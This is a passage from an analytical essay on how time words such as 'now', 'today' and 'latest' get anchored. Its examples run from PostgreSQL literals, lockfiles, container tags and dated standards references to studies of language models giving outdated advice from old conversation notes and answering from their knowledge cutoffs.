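Users have also frozen the time in commands saved for repeated use. PostgreSQL lets a user prepare a command once and execute it many times. In *BUG #6047*, wcting163 (2011) complained that a prepared command containing `'today'` still returned the date it was prepared when executed on a later day. Lane replied that this was not a bug and that the developers would not change it.

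When a saved function contains the quoted word `'now'`, the database can convert it to a fixed time on the function's first run in a session and reuse that time for later calls. The recorded time can then differ from both the time the function was written and the time it was called. *BUG #13812* (Howard, 2015) describes a function that stamps a row with `'now'`. Two calls a couple of seconds apart both recorded 12:42:09. With `now()` instead, two calls about five seconds apart recorded 12:43:38 and 12:43:43.

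In Howard's case, the quoted word always refers to the time when the database reads it. When someone creates a table, the database reads the definition almost immediately, so the reading time can't be told apart from the writing time. With a function, the database may read the word years after someone wrote it.

In October 2020 van Dam described, in *date/time special values incorrectly cached as constant in plpgsql*, daily jobs that went wrong because a function that used `'today'` kept using an old date. The jobs ran over a connection that stayed open for a long time. The fault was especially hard to find because each new connection made the database read the word again, so the jobs worked whenever he called them by hand from a new connection, and in every test he could devise. He could see some use for a word that means the time a table was created, but none for one that means the time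 a function first ran in a particular process.

He proposed that the database turn these words into function calls, but the developers changed the manual instead. The old warning had implied that only column defaults were affected. The new one, in PostgreSQL's *Doc: caution against misuse of 'now' and related datetime literals*, covers any command that a user saves to run later, and cautions that the converted time may remain in use "long after it becomes stale". The developers still consider the quoted words fine in a command that a user types and runs at once. In *Default for date field* (Lane and Shepard, 2019), Lane likewise called `'today'` perfectly sensible in an immediate insertion. As in conversation, the choice of anchor makes no difference when the command runs as soon as someone gives it.

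Clearer documentation has not ended the confusion. Coleman (2024), in *Should we document how column DEFAULT expressions work?*, told the developers that he had repeatedly had to explain to users what the quotation marks do. In the replies, Álvaro Herrera said people had been asking about `'now'` in defaults for decades. David Johnston said he used to assume the opposite of the actual rule. He had guessed, reasonably, that the database would keep quoted text to evaluate later and would evaluate an unquoted expression at once.

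Peter Eisentraut suggested phasing out the quoted words, and asked his colleagues to imagine a database that accepted "random" as a number. David Rowley defended them because early evaluation has uses. If a table of orders is divided by month and a query contains a definite time from the start, the database can rule out most months while planning the search. A fixed time can also record when somebody ran a script.

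### A stored "current" that never stopped moving

According to an old edition of PostgreSQL's *Date/Time Types*, early versions of the database resolved `'now'` when someone inserted a value, but resolved `'current'` every time someone retrieved it. If a shop had stored `'current'` as the time of an order, an employee who looked it up later would have seen the time of the lookup instead of the time of the order.

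The developers removed the value 'current' in version 7.2. Lane, in *Re: Date/time value 'current' no longer available*, called the value a "poorly-considered hack" inherited from Berkeley, the university where the project began. When a user asked how to move stored data containing 'current' to the new version, Eisentraut told him to change his application and then repair the data before upgrading.

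The history supports Ismail's distinction between plans and beliefs. A default such as `now()` is a plan, and it is useful because the time it refers to changes with each new order. The row it produces is a record of what happened, and a record of when an order arrived is useless if the time changes whenever someone reads it. The shop's developer therefore needs an instruction that takes the current time for each order and stores it as a fixed value.

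### Three answers to "what time is it?"

A rule that interprets "now" as the time of execution must also specify which moment of execution counts. In PostgreSQL, `now()` returns the start time of the current transaction, a group of commands that takes effect as a whole or not at all. Its value stays the same throughout the transaction. `statement_timestamp()` returns the time when the database received the latest command, and `clock_timestamp()` returns the actual time when it is called.

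Suppose a transaction starts just before midnight on 20 November 2026 and its second command asks for the time in all three ways:

| Function | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `now()` | start of the transaction | 20 November, 23:59:58 |
| `statement_timestamp()` | arrival of the second command | 21 November, 00:00:01 |
| `clock_timestamp()` | the instant of the call | 21 November, 00:00:03 |

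The three answers fall on two different days, so a customer could see two different versions of "today's offer". PostgreSQL's developers consider the unchanging `now()` a feature because it gives all the changes in one transaction the same time. An order and its payment, if recorded in one transaction, cannot be dated on different days. The developers add that other database systems may advance the time more often.

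*Does anyone really know what time it is?* (2018), a short guide for PostgreSQL users, recommends `now()` or `statement_timestamp()` for selecting rows, because the time must stay constant while a search runs. It suggests `clock_timestamp()` mostly for code inside procedures that needs the actual time. Developers who insert the date into a chat assistant's system prompt similarly choose between setting it at the start of the conversation and updating it with each new message.

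### Fixed and floating versions of software

Most programs depend on packages, pieces of code that other people write and update. A developer lists the packages her program needs, and an installation tool fetches them from a registry, a public store of packages. For each package, she can name an exact version or a range of acceptable ones. Given a range, the tool normally picks the highest version in it that is available when the tool runs, so the same list can install different versions on different dates.

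A lockfile records the exact software versions chosen from the range a developer allows. The package manager writes this file when it first works out which versions to install, and later installations that follow the file use the same versions. The range stays in the developer's list, much as the word "latest" might stay in a document beside a note of what it meant on a particular day. The lockfile changes when someone asks the package manager for an update.

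Suppose the shop's website needs a package whose releases have the same numbers and dates as the coffee-machine software described earlier.

| What the developer specifies | Installed on 3 March 2025 | Installed afresh on 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 2.9.0 | 2.9.0 | 2.9.0 |
| any finished 2.9 release | 2.9.1 | 2.9.2 |
| any finished 3.x release | 3.0.0 | 3.3.0 |
| any finished 3.x release, with a lockfile from 3 March 2025 | 3.0.0 | 3.0.0 |

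The exact reference to 2.9.0 is the most predictable but also the most dangerous, because 2.9.1 fixed a security flaw. The fix was already out on 3 March, and the website would still lack it in November 2026. A range avoids this, but it lets in code that nobody at the shop has examined. Version 3.3.0 might break the checkout page. It might also contain malicious code if someone had stolen the publisher's password, and the tool would install it anyway.

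The range limited to 2.9 releases is a compromise. It accepts fixes to the old branch and excludes new features, provided the publisher puts each kind of change in the right branch. Another compromise is to keep a lockfile and have a program propose updates for a person to approve. The reference then stays fixed between reviews, and the shop decides how often to review updates.

### Who moves the "latest" label

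A container image is a program packaged with nearly everything it needs to run, and registries let users request one by tag or by digest. A tag is a floating reference, a name that the publisher attaches to an image and can usually move to another one. A digest is a fixed reference, a long number calculated from the image's contents, so any change to the contents produces a different digest. A developer who specifies a digest gets exactly that image, or nothing if the publisher has deleted it.

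The tag "latest" on a container image is just a name, and it need not point to the newest image. Tools commonly use it when a user gives no tag. If the publisher releases an image under the tag "3.3.0" and forgets to move "latest", users who ask for "latest" still get the older 3.2.0. Package registries can have the same problem. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, a publisher can attach "latest" to an older version, and people who don't specify a version get that one. The registry only looks up where the label points, so whoever moves the label decides which versions are eligible, how to order them and what counts as available.

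A floating tag can also unintentionally leave a machine on one version. Docker, a popular tool for running containers, normally uses a copy of the image that is already on the machine. A server that fetched "latest" in March 2025 may therefore still be running the March image in November 2026, although its instructions still use "latest" and the publisher has moved the tag many times. Van Dam's daily jobs failed in much the same way, because the word looked current but its value was left over from the first reading.

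### Editions of standards and regulations

Technical standards often refer to other standards, which may change. The Directives of ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, state that "for dated references, only the edition cited applies." If a reference has no date, the latest edition applies, including any amendments. For example, the Directives' own list cites ISO 128-30, a standard for technical drawings, without a date, so its latest edition applies.

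A reference to a particular clause or table is safer with a date, since the next edition may renumber it. An undated reference suits a writer willing to accept changes she hasn't seen. The rule that an undated reference means the latest edition doesn't specify when the edition must be the latest. A manufacturer who designs a machine in March 2025 and has it inspected in November 2026 could therefore face two different editions.

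oneM2M's *Informative references*, from a body that writes standards for communication between machines, applies the same rule under the names "specific" and "non-specific". DICOM, the standard for medical images, takes a middle course. Its list gives the editions that were valid at publication, and DICOM's *Normative References* encourages readers to look into using newer ones. This resembles a lockfile with a reminder attached, and the reader has to do the work. One entry is the 1989 edition of Part 3 of the ISO/IEC Directives, on drafting international standards. The drafting rules in ISO/IEC (2021) are in Part 2 and have a different title, so a reader looking for the latest edition of Part 3 could miss them.

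US federal agencies may make a private standard part of a regulation by citing it instead of reprinting it, which the Office of the Federal Register (2023) calls incorporation by reference. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), the government's collection of agency rules, this covers only the edition that the Office's director approved: "Future amendments or revisions of the publication are not included." The agency's wording must be "precise" and "complete", according to eCFR's *What is the proper language of incorporation?* It must include the publication's title, date and edition, among other things, according to a copy of the same section on CustomsMobile, a website about customs rules.

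Suppose a federal rule requires coffee machines to meet the 2019 edition of a private safety standard, and the private body publishes a stricter edition in 2025. A machine that meets only the 2019 edition still complies. *How does an agency change or remove an approved incorporation?* (2022), another section of the Code, requires the agency to publish a notice if it wants to change the edition. The fixed reference keeps a private body from changing federal law by printing a new edition, but it also means the law can require an outdated safety test for years. Some agencies once enforced newer editions while the Code still cited the old ones, so a company that relied on the printed rule could have followed the wrong edition.

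A contract can use a floating or a fixed reference to another document. If it says "The supplier shall comply with the Safety Code as amended from time to time", the supplier must follow later changes to the code. "The Safety Code as in force on the date of this agreement" is a fixed reference. A floating reference is convenient when a legislature or an independent body controls the code. If the customer controls it, the customer can change the supplier's obligations, so the supplier may want a right to object or leave.

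### English has no quotation-mark rule

In all these systems, the form of a reference determines which time it refers to. PostgreSQL treats `'now'` and `now()` differently, and standards writers include a date to make a reference fixed or omit it to make the reference floating. English has clear forms too, such as "as amended from time to time", but people who write prompts and notes mostly write "now", which can refer to any of several times.

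A developer also could not fix this by giving all English time words a single rule, because the shop's prompt needs late evaluation for its prices and early evaluation for its Monday closing. PostgreSQL can have one rule for each form because its users have to learn the forms, but reports since 1999 show that many of them still guess wrong.

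## Experiments on language models that return to old notes

Unlike PostgreSQL, which has a fixed rule for `'now'`, language models have no fixed rule for "now" or "tonight", so researchers have to show a model old text to find out which time it uses. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested assistants whose users return to a conversation weeks after the date of an appointment in the saved notes.

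### An appointment that passed during the break

In one invented case, a user talks to a chat assistant on 1 March 2026 about a health check on 6 May at 9 a.m. The saved notes contain the booking, advice on preparing for it, an unrelated invitation, and the user's plan to rest tonight and resume the preparations tomorrow. On 5 June the user reopens the conversation and asks how to spend tonight, given the information the assistant already has. The notes contain no record of whether the user attended, missed or rescheduled the health check.

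"Tonight" in the notes means the evening of 1 March, when the user made the plan, but in the question it means the evening of 5 June. If the user had asked on 5 May, a sensible assistant would have helped with the preparations. On 5 June it would drop the preparations, and perhaps suggest an early night and ask what happened about the health check.

Su and colleagues wrote cases like this for 14 kinds of event, including visa interviews and thesis defences, and added five more kinds in two of their conditions. They left the notes alone and moved a virtual clock. They also varied how the model could learn the time:

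| Condition | How the model could learn the time | Days tested, relative to the appointment | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | it could call a clock, and the question gave no date | 1 before, 30 and 120 after | 210 |
| Delivered | the user's request began with the current date and time | 1 before, 30 and 120 after | 210 |
| Forced | the conversation already contained a clock reading | 30 and 120 after | 190 |
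| Relation | a note gave the current date, the appointment date and whether the appointment date had passed | 30 and 120 after | 190 |
| User-reference | the user asked for an answer as of a named date, and the clock agreed | 15 before, 30 after | 140 |

The 940 responses came from five "model routes", or models the researchers reached through one commercial gateway: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, hy3 and qwen3-vl-plus. All except qwen3-vl-plus show the reasoning text they produce before answering. Another language model, GLM-5.3-flash, read each answer without knowing its condition and judged whether the answer treated the appointment as still to come. Some answers got no clear label, so the totals below vary.

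### Checking the clock and ignoring it

The models could mostly do the calendar arithmetic. Su and colleagues asked each one 70 direct questions about dates, and four of the five got at least 69 right. The fifth, qwen3-vl-plus, got 57 right and missed 13 of the 14 questions on classifying a past date.

The four models with visible reasoning also looked up the time mostly when the question gave no date. They called the clock in 157 of 168 responses to undated questions, but in only 30 of 168 responses to questions that included a date. By contrast, qwen3-vl-plus called the clock in one of 42 responses to undated questions.

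Models often gave outdated advice even after checking the time. Among answers given after the appointment date, 42 of the 92 from models that had checked the clock still treated the appointment as upcoming, compared with 31 of the 32 from models that had not. Another comparison used 40 pairs of answers, each from the same model about the same event, with one given the day before the appointment and the other thirty days after it. All 40 earlier answers correctly treated the appointment as upcoming, and 17 of the later ones still did.

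Su and colleagues pooled 346 responses written after the appointment date by models that show their reasoning and had either checked the clock or received the date. In 342 of them, the reasoning correctly included the fact that the appointment date had passed. Yet 120 of the 346 final answers treated the appointment as upcoming, including 116 that contradicted the reasoning before them.

In the health check case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash checked the clock and noted in its reasoning that 6 May was a month ago. But it then told the user to write down the details of the 6 May appointment, check the name, ID number and clinic location, go to bed early and try again tomorrow. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash received the same clock reading, dropped the old plan and asked which upcoming event the user had in mind.

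In the 116 cases, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's visible reasoning contradicts its advice. This does not quite show that the model identified the date and then disregarded it, because a model's visible reasoning may not be a full account of how it arrives at an answer. The user gets wrong advice either way.

The models differed enormously. The columns for the conditions in this table show how many answers given after the appointment date still treated the appointment as upcoming:

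| Model | Natural | Delivered | Forced | Relation | Reasoning said the date had passed, but the answer ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 27 of 38 | 0 of 37 | 58 of 87 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 22 of 26 | 17 of 27 | 21 of 38 | 0 of 38 | 53 of 88 |
| hy3 | 5 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 0 of 37 | 0 of 38 | 5 of 87 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 of 21 | 0 of 26 | 0 of 37 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 84 |
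| qwen3-vl-plus | 25 of 26 | 2 of 28 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 38 | no visible reasoning |
| All | 73 of 124 | 32 of 132 | 48 of 188 | 0 of 189 | 116 of 346 |

Two models account for 111 of the 116 contradictions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never made the mistake in these conditions, but the closely related DeepSeek-V4-Flash made it in most of its answers when it had to find the date itself. The overall rate of 42 in 92 depends heavily on which models the researchers included, so it can't be generalized to all language models.

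All the cases are synthetic and in Chinese, and all five models come from Chinese developers, so the study doesn't show how the leading American models would do. Automated judges scored the answers. A second judge from a different family agreed with GLM-5.3-flash about upcoming appointments in 366 of 379 cases, but two language models can both miss something a human reader would notice. Results also varied between runs. Of the 48 tests the researchers repeated, only 35 got the same label every time.

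### What telling the model the time changed

Su and colleagues paired each answer from the other conditions with the same model's answer about the same event when it had to find the date itself. Stating the current date in the request cut the number of answers that treated the appointment as upcoming from 71 to 28 across 118 pairs. Putting a clock reading into the conversation cut it from 73 to 32 across 124 pairs. Stating that the appointment date had passed cut it from 73 to 0 across 123 pairs.

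More than half of the improvement from stating the date came from qwen3-vl-plus, which had never checked the clock after an appointment date. Its count fell from 25 to 1 in 26 pairs, while the total for the other four models fell from 46 to 27 in 92. The supplied clock reading did even less for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose count fell from 21 to 19 in 25 pairs, unsurprisingly, since that model had nearly always looked up the time already. Adding the date to a prompt therefore fixes the problem for an assistant that lacks the date, but may do little for one that has it and doesn't use it.

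The researchers conclude that working out how the two dates relate is the main bottleneck, but 342 of their 346 traces already contained the conclusion that the date had passed. The note in the Relation condition may have worked because it gave the model that conclusion as a fact, which made the answer more likely to take account of it. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

The User-reference condition supports the idea that the date's prominence matters. When the user asked for an answer as of a date thirty days after the appointment, none of 69 answers treated the appointment as upcoming, although nobody had told the model that it was over. When the request began with that date but the question didn't refer to it, 11 of 62 answers still treated the appointment as upcoming.

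In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) found a similar difference in models including OpenAI's GPT-6. Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34 in July 2025, and the researchers asked models that had learned about the reform which province an old address was in. With reasoning off and the current date in the system prompt, 10 of 12 models still named only the old province in 68 to 100% of their answers. With reasoning on, GPT-6 still did so in at least 70% of its answers. But when the question itself began with "as of" and the date, seven of the eight models tested with reasoning never named only the old province.

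They also gave six models a tool for looking up the date, without telling them to use it and with reasoning off. Five never called it. The sixth, GPT-6-Luna, called it for 29% of the questions and then answered with the old province every time. These were single runs on 80 addresses, and an address that names an abolished district may prompt a model to answer in the old terms. The outdated fact also came from training data, while in Su and colleagues' cases it came from a note. Still, the result makes it less likely that only two Chinese models fail to act on a date they have.

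### The opposite mistake

A planned event may not have happened even though its date has passed. When Su and colleagues told the models that the appointment date had passed, 102 of 189 answers contained wording associated with a completed event. An assistant might say "now that the visa interview is behind you" to someone who overslept, missed it and needs to book another.

The count of 102 came from a word list that also caught hedged wording, such as "if you have already had the interview". The number of answers that wrongly assumed completion is therefore probably lower, though nobody has counted them by hand.

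The scoring was also strict about answers that only asked a question. Of the 88 scorable answers that the model gave after checking the clock, the judge accepted 41. It rejected all 41 that treated the appointment as upcoming, and six others that asked which event the user meant without suggesting anything for the evening. I would count some of those six as good answers, because a question may be more useful than advice based on a guess when the notes don't give the outcome.

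### Deciding whether old information still holds

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) studies the related decision of whether an assistant should reuse information it has already looked up or look it up again. If a user asks a question that depends on a share price the assistant looked up earlier, the assistant can reuse the price after three seconds but should look again after three hours. It can still reuse the radius of the Earth after three months.

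Their dataset, TicToc, contains 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios, each ending in a question that the assistant could answer from earlier information or by calling a tool again. Every conversation has three versions with different gaps before the final question. The gaps average three seconds, three minutes and three hours for fast-changing things such as share prices, and three minutes, three days and three months for slow-changing things such as tax rules. At least five people judged each version, and the researchers kept the 3,016 versions on which people clearly preferred one of the two actions.

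They scored 18 models by how often they did what people preferred:

score = ½ × (share of "look again" cases in which the model called the tool + share of "answer directly" cases in which it did not)

A model that always calls the tool scores 50%, and so does one that guesses. Without timestamps on the messages, the models had no way to tell the three versions apart, so even the best scored just over 55%. With timestamps, no model scored above 65%. Stating the elapsed time, so that the model did not have to subtract timestamps, added at most four points for a few models and nothing for most.

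Timestamps usually made the models call tools more often, both when people saw a need for it and when they saw none. Models also called tools more in longer conversations, even among conversations with similar time gaps. They may use the number of messages to judge how old the information is, in which case they could underestimate its age when a user returns to a short conversation after three months.

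In the Qwen3 models that Cheng and colleagues examined, fewer than 4% of the visible reasoning traces contained a timestamp, and fewer than 16% contained any word about time. Those models mostly failed to mention the time, whereas in Su and colleagues' traces, DeepSeek-V4-Flash mentioned it and then gave outdated advice. The questions may explain part of the difference. A user who asks about "tonight" gives the model a reason to think about the date, but the instructions for generating TicToc's conversations excluded words such as "still" from the final message. TicToc therefore tests whether a model can judge when information is out of date, and provides little evidence about how it interprets time words.

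A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most of the other models. Training worked much better. The researchers trained five open models with at most 8 billion parameters on 50 scenarios, using direct preference optimisation, a method that makes a model more likely to produce the preferred of two responses. All five improved greatly on the other 26 scenarios.

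That suggests the weakness comes at least partly from what models are trained to do, and that small models can learn to do better. The study has no comparable result for large models and tested no models released in 2026. Its target was human preference, which is a reasonable guide to when people would want an assistant to check but doesn't show whether the share price had moved.

### Does "tonight" move to the new conversation?

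Su and colleagues suggest that models interpret "tonight" and "tomorrow" in old notes relative to the new conversation. They call this deictic re-anchoring. In Kaplan's terms, the model would apply the rule for "tomorrow" to the context of 5 June when it should use that of 1 March. The health check answer fits this explanation well, because its advice to sleep early and try again tomorrow repeats the March plan almost word for word.

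They offer two other explanations. Models trained to be helpful may use the most concrete material, which in these notes is the preparation checklist. Or a model may call the clock as a routine first step that has little influence on the text it writes afterwards. All three explanations could be true together, and the experiment can't show how much each contributes.

Every case has "tonight" in both the saved plan and the new question. To show that the word causes the mistake, the researchers would have needed a version in which the plan says "the evening of 1 March" and nothing else changes.

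Their score also measures whether the answer treats the appointment as upcoming. A model could misread the old plan as a plan for 5 June, tell the user to rest tonight, and pass, because rest is acceptable advice for that evening. Another could list the documents to bring on 6 May without interpreting "tonight" in the plan, since the list is in the preparation notes. The test from the day before the appointment has the same weakness. By 5 May the "tonight" in the health check notes was already nine weeks old, so taking it to mean the evening of the new conversation would have been just as wrong as in June. But an answer that did so could still count as correct, because the health check had not happened yet.

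Su and colleagues support re-anchoring by pointing out that the mistake became more common as time passed. When the conversation included a clock reading, 18 of 93 answers contained the mistake after 30 days and 30 of 93 after 120. However, re-anchoring wouldn't explain this rise, because a model that moves "tonight" to the evening of the new question should do so whether the note is one month old or four. The rise also didn't appear when the models had to call the clock themselves, with 34 of 55 answers containing the mistake after 30 days and 35 of 55 after 120. When the request stated the date, the counts were 11 and 19 of 62, a difference that could be due to chance.

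The best evidence for the explanation comes from an earlier study of quotation, not appointments. Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz (2025), in *Un-considering Contextual Information*, gave four models from 2024 short scenarios with and without quotation marks. Suppose someone says on Thursday, "On Monday Peter said, 'The shop opens tomorrow.'" The shop opens on Tuesday. If the speaker instead says, "On Monday Peter said that the shop opens tomorrow", it opens on Friday. The models usually chose the Friday kind of reading even inside quotation marks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so every time, GPT-4o 94% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 83%.

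Those models read an old "tomorrow" as relative to the present conversation, even though the grammar clearly ruled that out. This is the mistake that Su and colleagues suspect. But GPT-4o wrote the multiple-choice questions, and the models are now two years old. The study also tested quoted remarks rather than instructions, so it doesn't show how a model would act on an old note.

In *SAG-Mem-1.0 Technical Report*, Wu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested their own memory system and came closer to changing only the time word. They showed a model old messages with dated headings and asked about the events in them. In one version, they also added a calendar date after each expression such as "yesterday". The added dates raised accuracy from 61% to 79% on 321 time-related questions from LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, but only from 75% to 77% on 133 questions from another test,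 LongMemEval.

The LoCoMo result suggests that a model can see the writing date and still fail to connect it with a word that depends on it, such as "yesterday". It doesn't show that the model counted "yesterday" from the present, because the model may have miscounted. The questions also asked the model to recall past events rather than carry out instructions.

### A test that isolates the anchor

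Searches of preprints turn up no experiment from 2026 that varies only the time word in a stored instruction or only the date it was written, though one may exist elsewhere. Phan and Nguyen added the Vietnamese for "currently" to some of their questions about old addresses. Three Claude models then named the new province first in 92 to 100% of their answers, about as often as when the question contained a date. But the models answered each question as soon as it was asked, so the test couldn't show whether "currently" referred to the time of writing or the time of execution.

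The coffee-machine shop could provide a cleaner test. Suppose the owner keeps a separate price list for each day in a folder and leaves the assistant a note saying "Email today's price list to the other branch." The assistant has to pick one file, and the date on that file shows which day it took "today" to mean, so nobody needs to judge the wording of an answer.

The experimenters would put a date on the note, let the assistant read it at the start of a conversation, and tell it to carry out the note when the conversation resumes months later. They would then change one date at a time:

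| Note dated | Assistant reads it | Assistant carries it out | File sent if "today" means the day of writing | File sent if it means the day of reading | File sent if it means the day of execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 20 November 2026 | 3 March | 1 June | 20 November |
| 4 March 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 20 November 2026 | 4 March | 1 June | 20 November |
| 3 March 2025 | 2 June 2026 | 20 November 2026 | 3 March | 2 June | 20 November |
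| 3 March 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 21 November 2026 | 3 March | 1 June | 21 November |

If the assistant picks a different file only when the note's date changes, it is interpreting the instruction relative to when the note was written. The folder should also contain lists for days after 21 November. Otherwise, an assistant that picked the newest file would seem to be interpreting the instruction relative to when it was carried out.

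Next, the experimenters would change the wording of the instruction while using the same dates. "The price list of 3 March 2025" should lead the assistant to the same file whatever day it carries out the instruction. If it gets this version wrong too, something other than the word "today" is causing the trouble. A version that says only "the price list" would show what the assistant does without a time word.

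The note should also be tested in the form of a report: "There is a mistake in line 4 of today's price list." As with the line about Mondays, the assistant should go by the day the note was written. An assistant that always goes by the day it acts on the note would send the right price list but look for the mistake in the wrong one.

To test Su and colleagues' explanation directly, someone could rerun the health check case with dates in place of "tonight" and "tomorrow" in the saved plan, with the preparation checklist removed, and with both changes. If re-anchoring causes the outdated advice, the dates should reduce it. If the model is relying on the checklist, the outdated advice should continue until the checklist is removed. The scorers should also record whether the answer presents the March plan as a plan for June, which the original score did not capture.

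Changing a date can affect answers for reasons unrelated to anchors. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) reports that switching between two plausible dates in the system prompt changed a median of 6.6% of benchmark answers from right to wrong or the reverse. In *Dating the Model* (2026), scores on a programming test shifted by an average of 4.81% when the date changed. The experiment therefore needs repeated runs and some tasks in which the date is irrelevant, to measure how much answers vary for other reasons.

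Claude Opus 5.5 named the new province first in 65% of its answers to one set of Phan and Nguyen's questions, and adding a prefix with no content raised that share to 92%. Experiments should therefore compare each change of wording with a neutral change. They should also keep the order of the notes and the format of their dates the same, because *StaleBench* (2026), a test of agents' memory for changing facts, found that both the order of the records and whether the year is visible affect how much harm outdated records do.

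The model must receive the note as the owner wrote it, not after processing by a memory prompt like the one in *DyadMem* (2026), which turns "yesterday" into a date. It would also be useful to run a version of the experiment in which the model has no clock, since it might then use a year from its training data. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) addresses a related question.

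Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoState*, demonstrate a good way to check that a language model's choices depend on the elapsed time itself. They trained a small model to choose actions such as refreshing stored data, and supplied the elapsed time as a number outside the prompt. The model chose correctly in 93% of cases, compared with 55% without the elapsed time and 33% when the researchers shuffled the times among the tasks. Since the text of each task stayed the same, the drop had to come from removing or shuffling the times.

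The experimenters could do the same with the owner's notes, swapping the dates at random and leaving every other word unchanged. If the assistant still sends the same files, it isn't using the writing date, regardless of what it writes in its visible reasoning.

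## Knowledge cutoffs and requests for the latest version

A language model without a clock or a way to look things up must rely on its training data to interpret "the latest version" in an instruction. Those data end at the knowledge cutoff, so the cutoff becomes a third possible anchor, besides the time the instruction was written and the time it is carried out. Neither the person who wrote the instruction nor the person who runs it chose the cutoff date, and often neither knows it.

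Suppose the developer of the coffee-machine shop's website uses a coding agent, a program in which a language model edits files and runs commands. On 3 March 2025 she adds a line to the project's instruction file: "For the order-form package, use the newest stable release." As described earlier, the package has an old 2.9 branch and a new branch that has reached 3.3.0. On 20 November 2026 she asks the agent to rebuild the order page. The agent's model has a knowledge cutoff of January 2026.

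| Anchor | Newest stable release, by number |
|---|---|
| writing time, 3 March 2025 | 3.0.0 |
| knowledge cutoff, January 2026 | 3.1.0 |
| execution time, 20 November 2026 | 3.3.0 |

The developer wants 3.3.0. From memory alone, the model can at best name 3.1.0, and it may name something older, because most of the code in its training data probably used earlier releases.

A reference anchored at the cutoff stays at January 2026, however much time passes, until the developer switches to a newer model. It then moves forward, even if nobody has edited the instruction or released a new version of the package. The reference is therefore neither fixed nor floating in the usual sense.

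### The year a model assumes

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* gives the best evidence that models have their own "now". The researchers gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probability of past verbs ("was", "were") with that of present and future ones ("is", "are", "will"). They defined a model's current year as the first year for which the present and future verbs were more likely. Across 13 models not yet trained to follow instructions, this year was on average about ten months from the end of the training data.

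The researchers also asked models directly what year it was. Two small OLMo 2 models gave consistent answers only after fine-tuning, a later stage of training on example conversations. Their answer was then 2023, the most common year in those conversations. When the researchers moved every year in the fine-tuning data forward by 200 and retrained a model on it, its answer was 2223.

A date in the system prompt changed the year a model named much more easily than the year its verbs implied. One version of the smaller OLMo 2 model, which had learned to use such a date, named the year in the prompt for 94.6% of 351 target years. The year implied by its verbs matched the prompt for only 1.7% of them and always stayed between 2019 and 2030. The best of nine other models used verbs that implied the right year 53% of the time. But the targets ran from 1900 to 2250, and moving a model ten months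 past its cutoff is a much smaller step. The study also didn't test words such as "latest", so it is unclear whether they would follow the year the model names or the year its verbs imply.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

A model's stated cutoff is the date its developer publishes. *Dated Data* (2024) contrasted it with the effective cutoff, the date up to which the model actually has information from a particular source, such as Wikipedia or a country's tax code. The two often differed considerably, partly because recent web collections contain a lot of old text and partly because developers have trouble removing near-duplicates from training data.

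The researchers in the current-year study applied the *Dated Data* method to Llama 3.1-8B, which has a cutoff of December 2023, and got an estimate of May 2019. They treat the 55-month gap as an error because they wanted to estimate when the training data ended. The 2019 date may be more useful to someone asking which version of an encyclopedia article best matches what the model learned.

A model's knowledge can also extend a few months past its stated cutoff, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). Asking the model for its cutoff is no more reliable. A table in *LLMLagBench* (2025) gives January 2025 as Anthropic's stated cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4, but the model's answer was April 2024. The benchmark's test found drops in the model's knowledge at February 2023 and December 2024.

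Even among releases that predate its cutoff, a model handles recent ones less well than old ones. *LibEvoBench* (2026) scored models on code for 29 versions of software libraries, separating functions that had changed between versions from those that had not. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose cutoffs are all later than every version in the test, still did worse on the changing functions than on the stable ones, and the gap grew towards the newest releases. For models whose cutoffs fell among the releases, scores on changing functions dropped by 4.8 points before the cutoff and by another 8.3 after it. The researchers attribute the decline to newer versions having been used in less code by the time of training. A model may therefore handle a package released a month before its cutoff almost as poorly as one released a month after it.

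### Old versions in new code

Studies of earlier models mostly counted deprecated functions, which a library's maintainers have told people to stop using. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites a rate of 25 to 38% across eight Python libraries, and *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites 37.4% for GPT-3.5. The likely cause, according to *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026), is that training data mix old and new uses of the same library.

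Newer studies look at version numbers, which show more directly which releases a model treats as current. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow and asked them to note a version beside each library they used. The models had no tools, so the versions came from memory. For every model, the median version predated the model's cutoff, by 9 to 31 months overall and by about 16 months for GPT-5.4.

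The models also tended to pick the same few versions. A popular library called requests has more than 50 releases, but 75% of the versions the models gave for it were 2.31.0. About 11% of all the version numbers they gave matched no published release.

The shortest and longest lags, 9 and 31 months, are doubtful. Six of the ten models had no official cutoff, so Wang and colleagues asked the models themselves. Kimi-K2.5, with the shortest lag, gave a date 21 months before its release, and Qwen3.5-397B, with the longest, gave a date only one month before its release. GPT-5.4's figure is more reliable because its developer provided the cutoff. But even official dates can be uncertain. Wang and colleagues list May 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while *LibEvoBench* lists August 2025.

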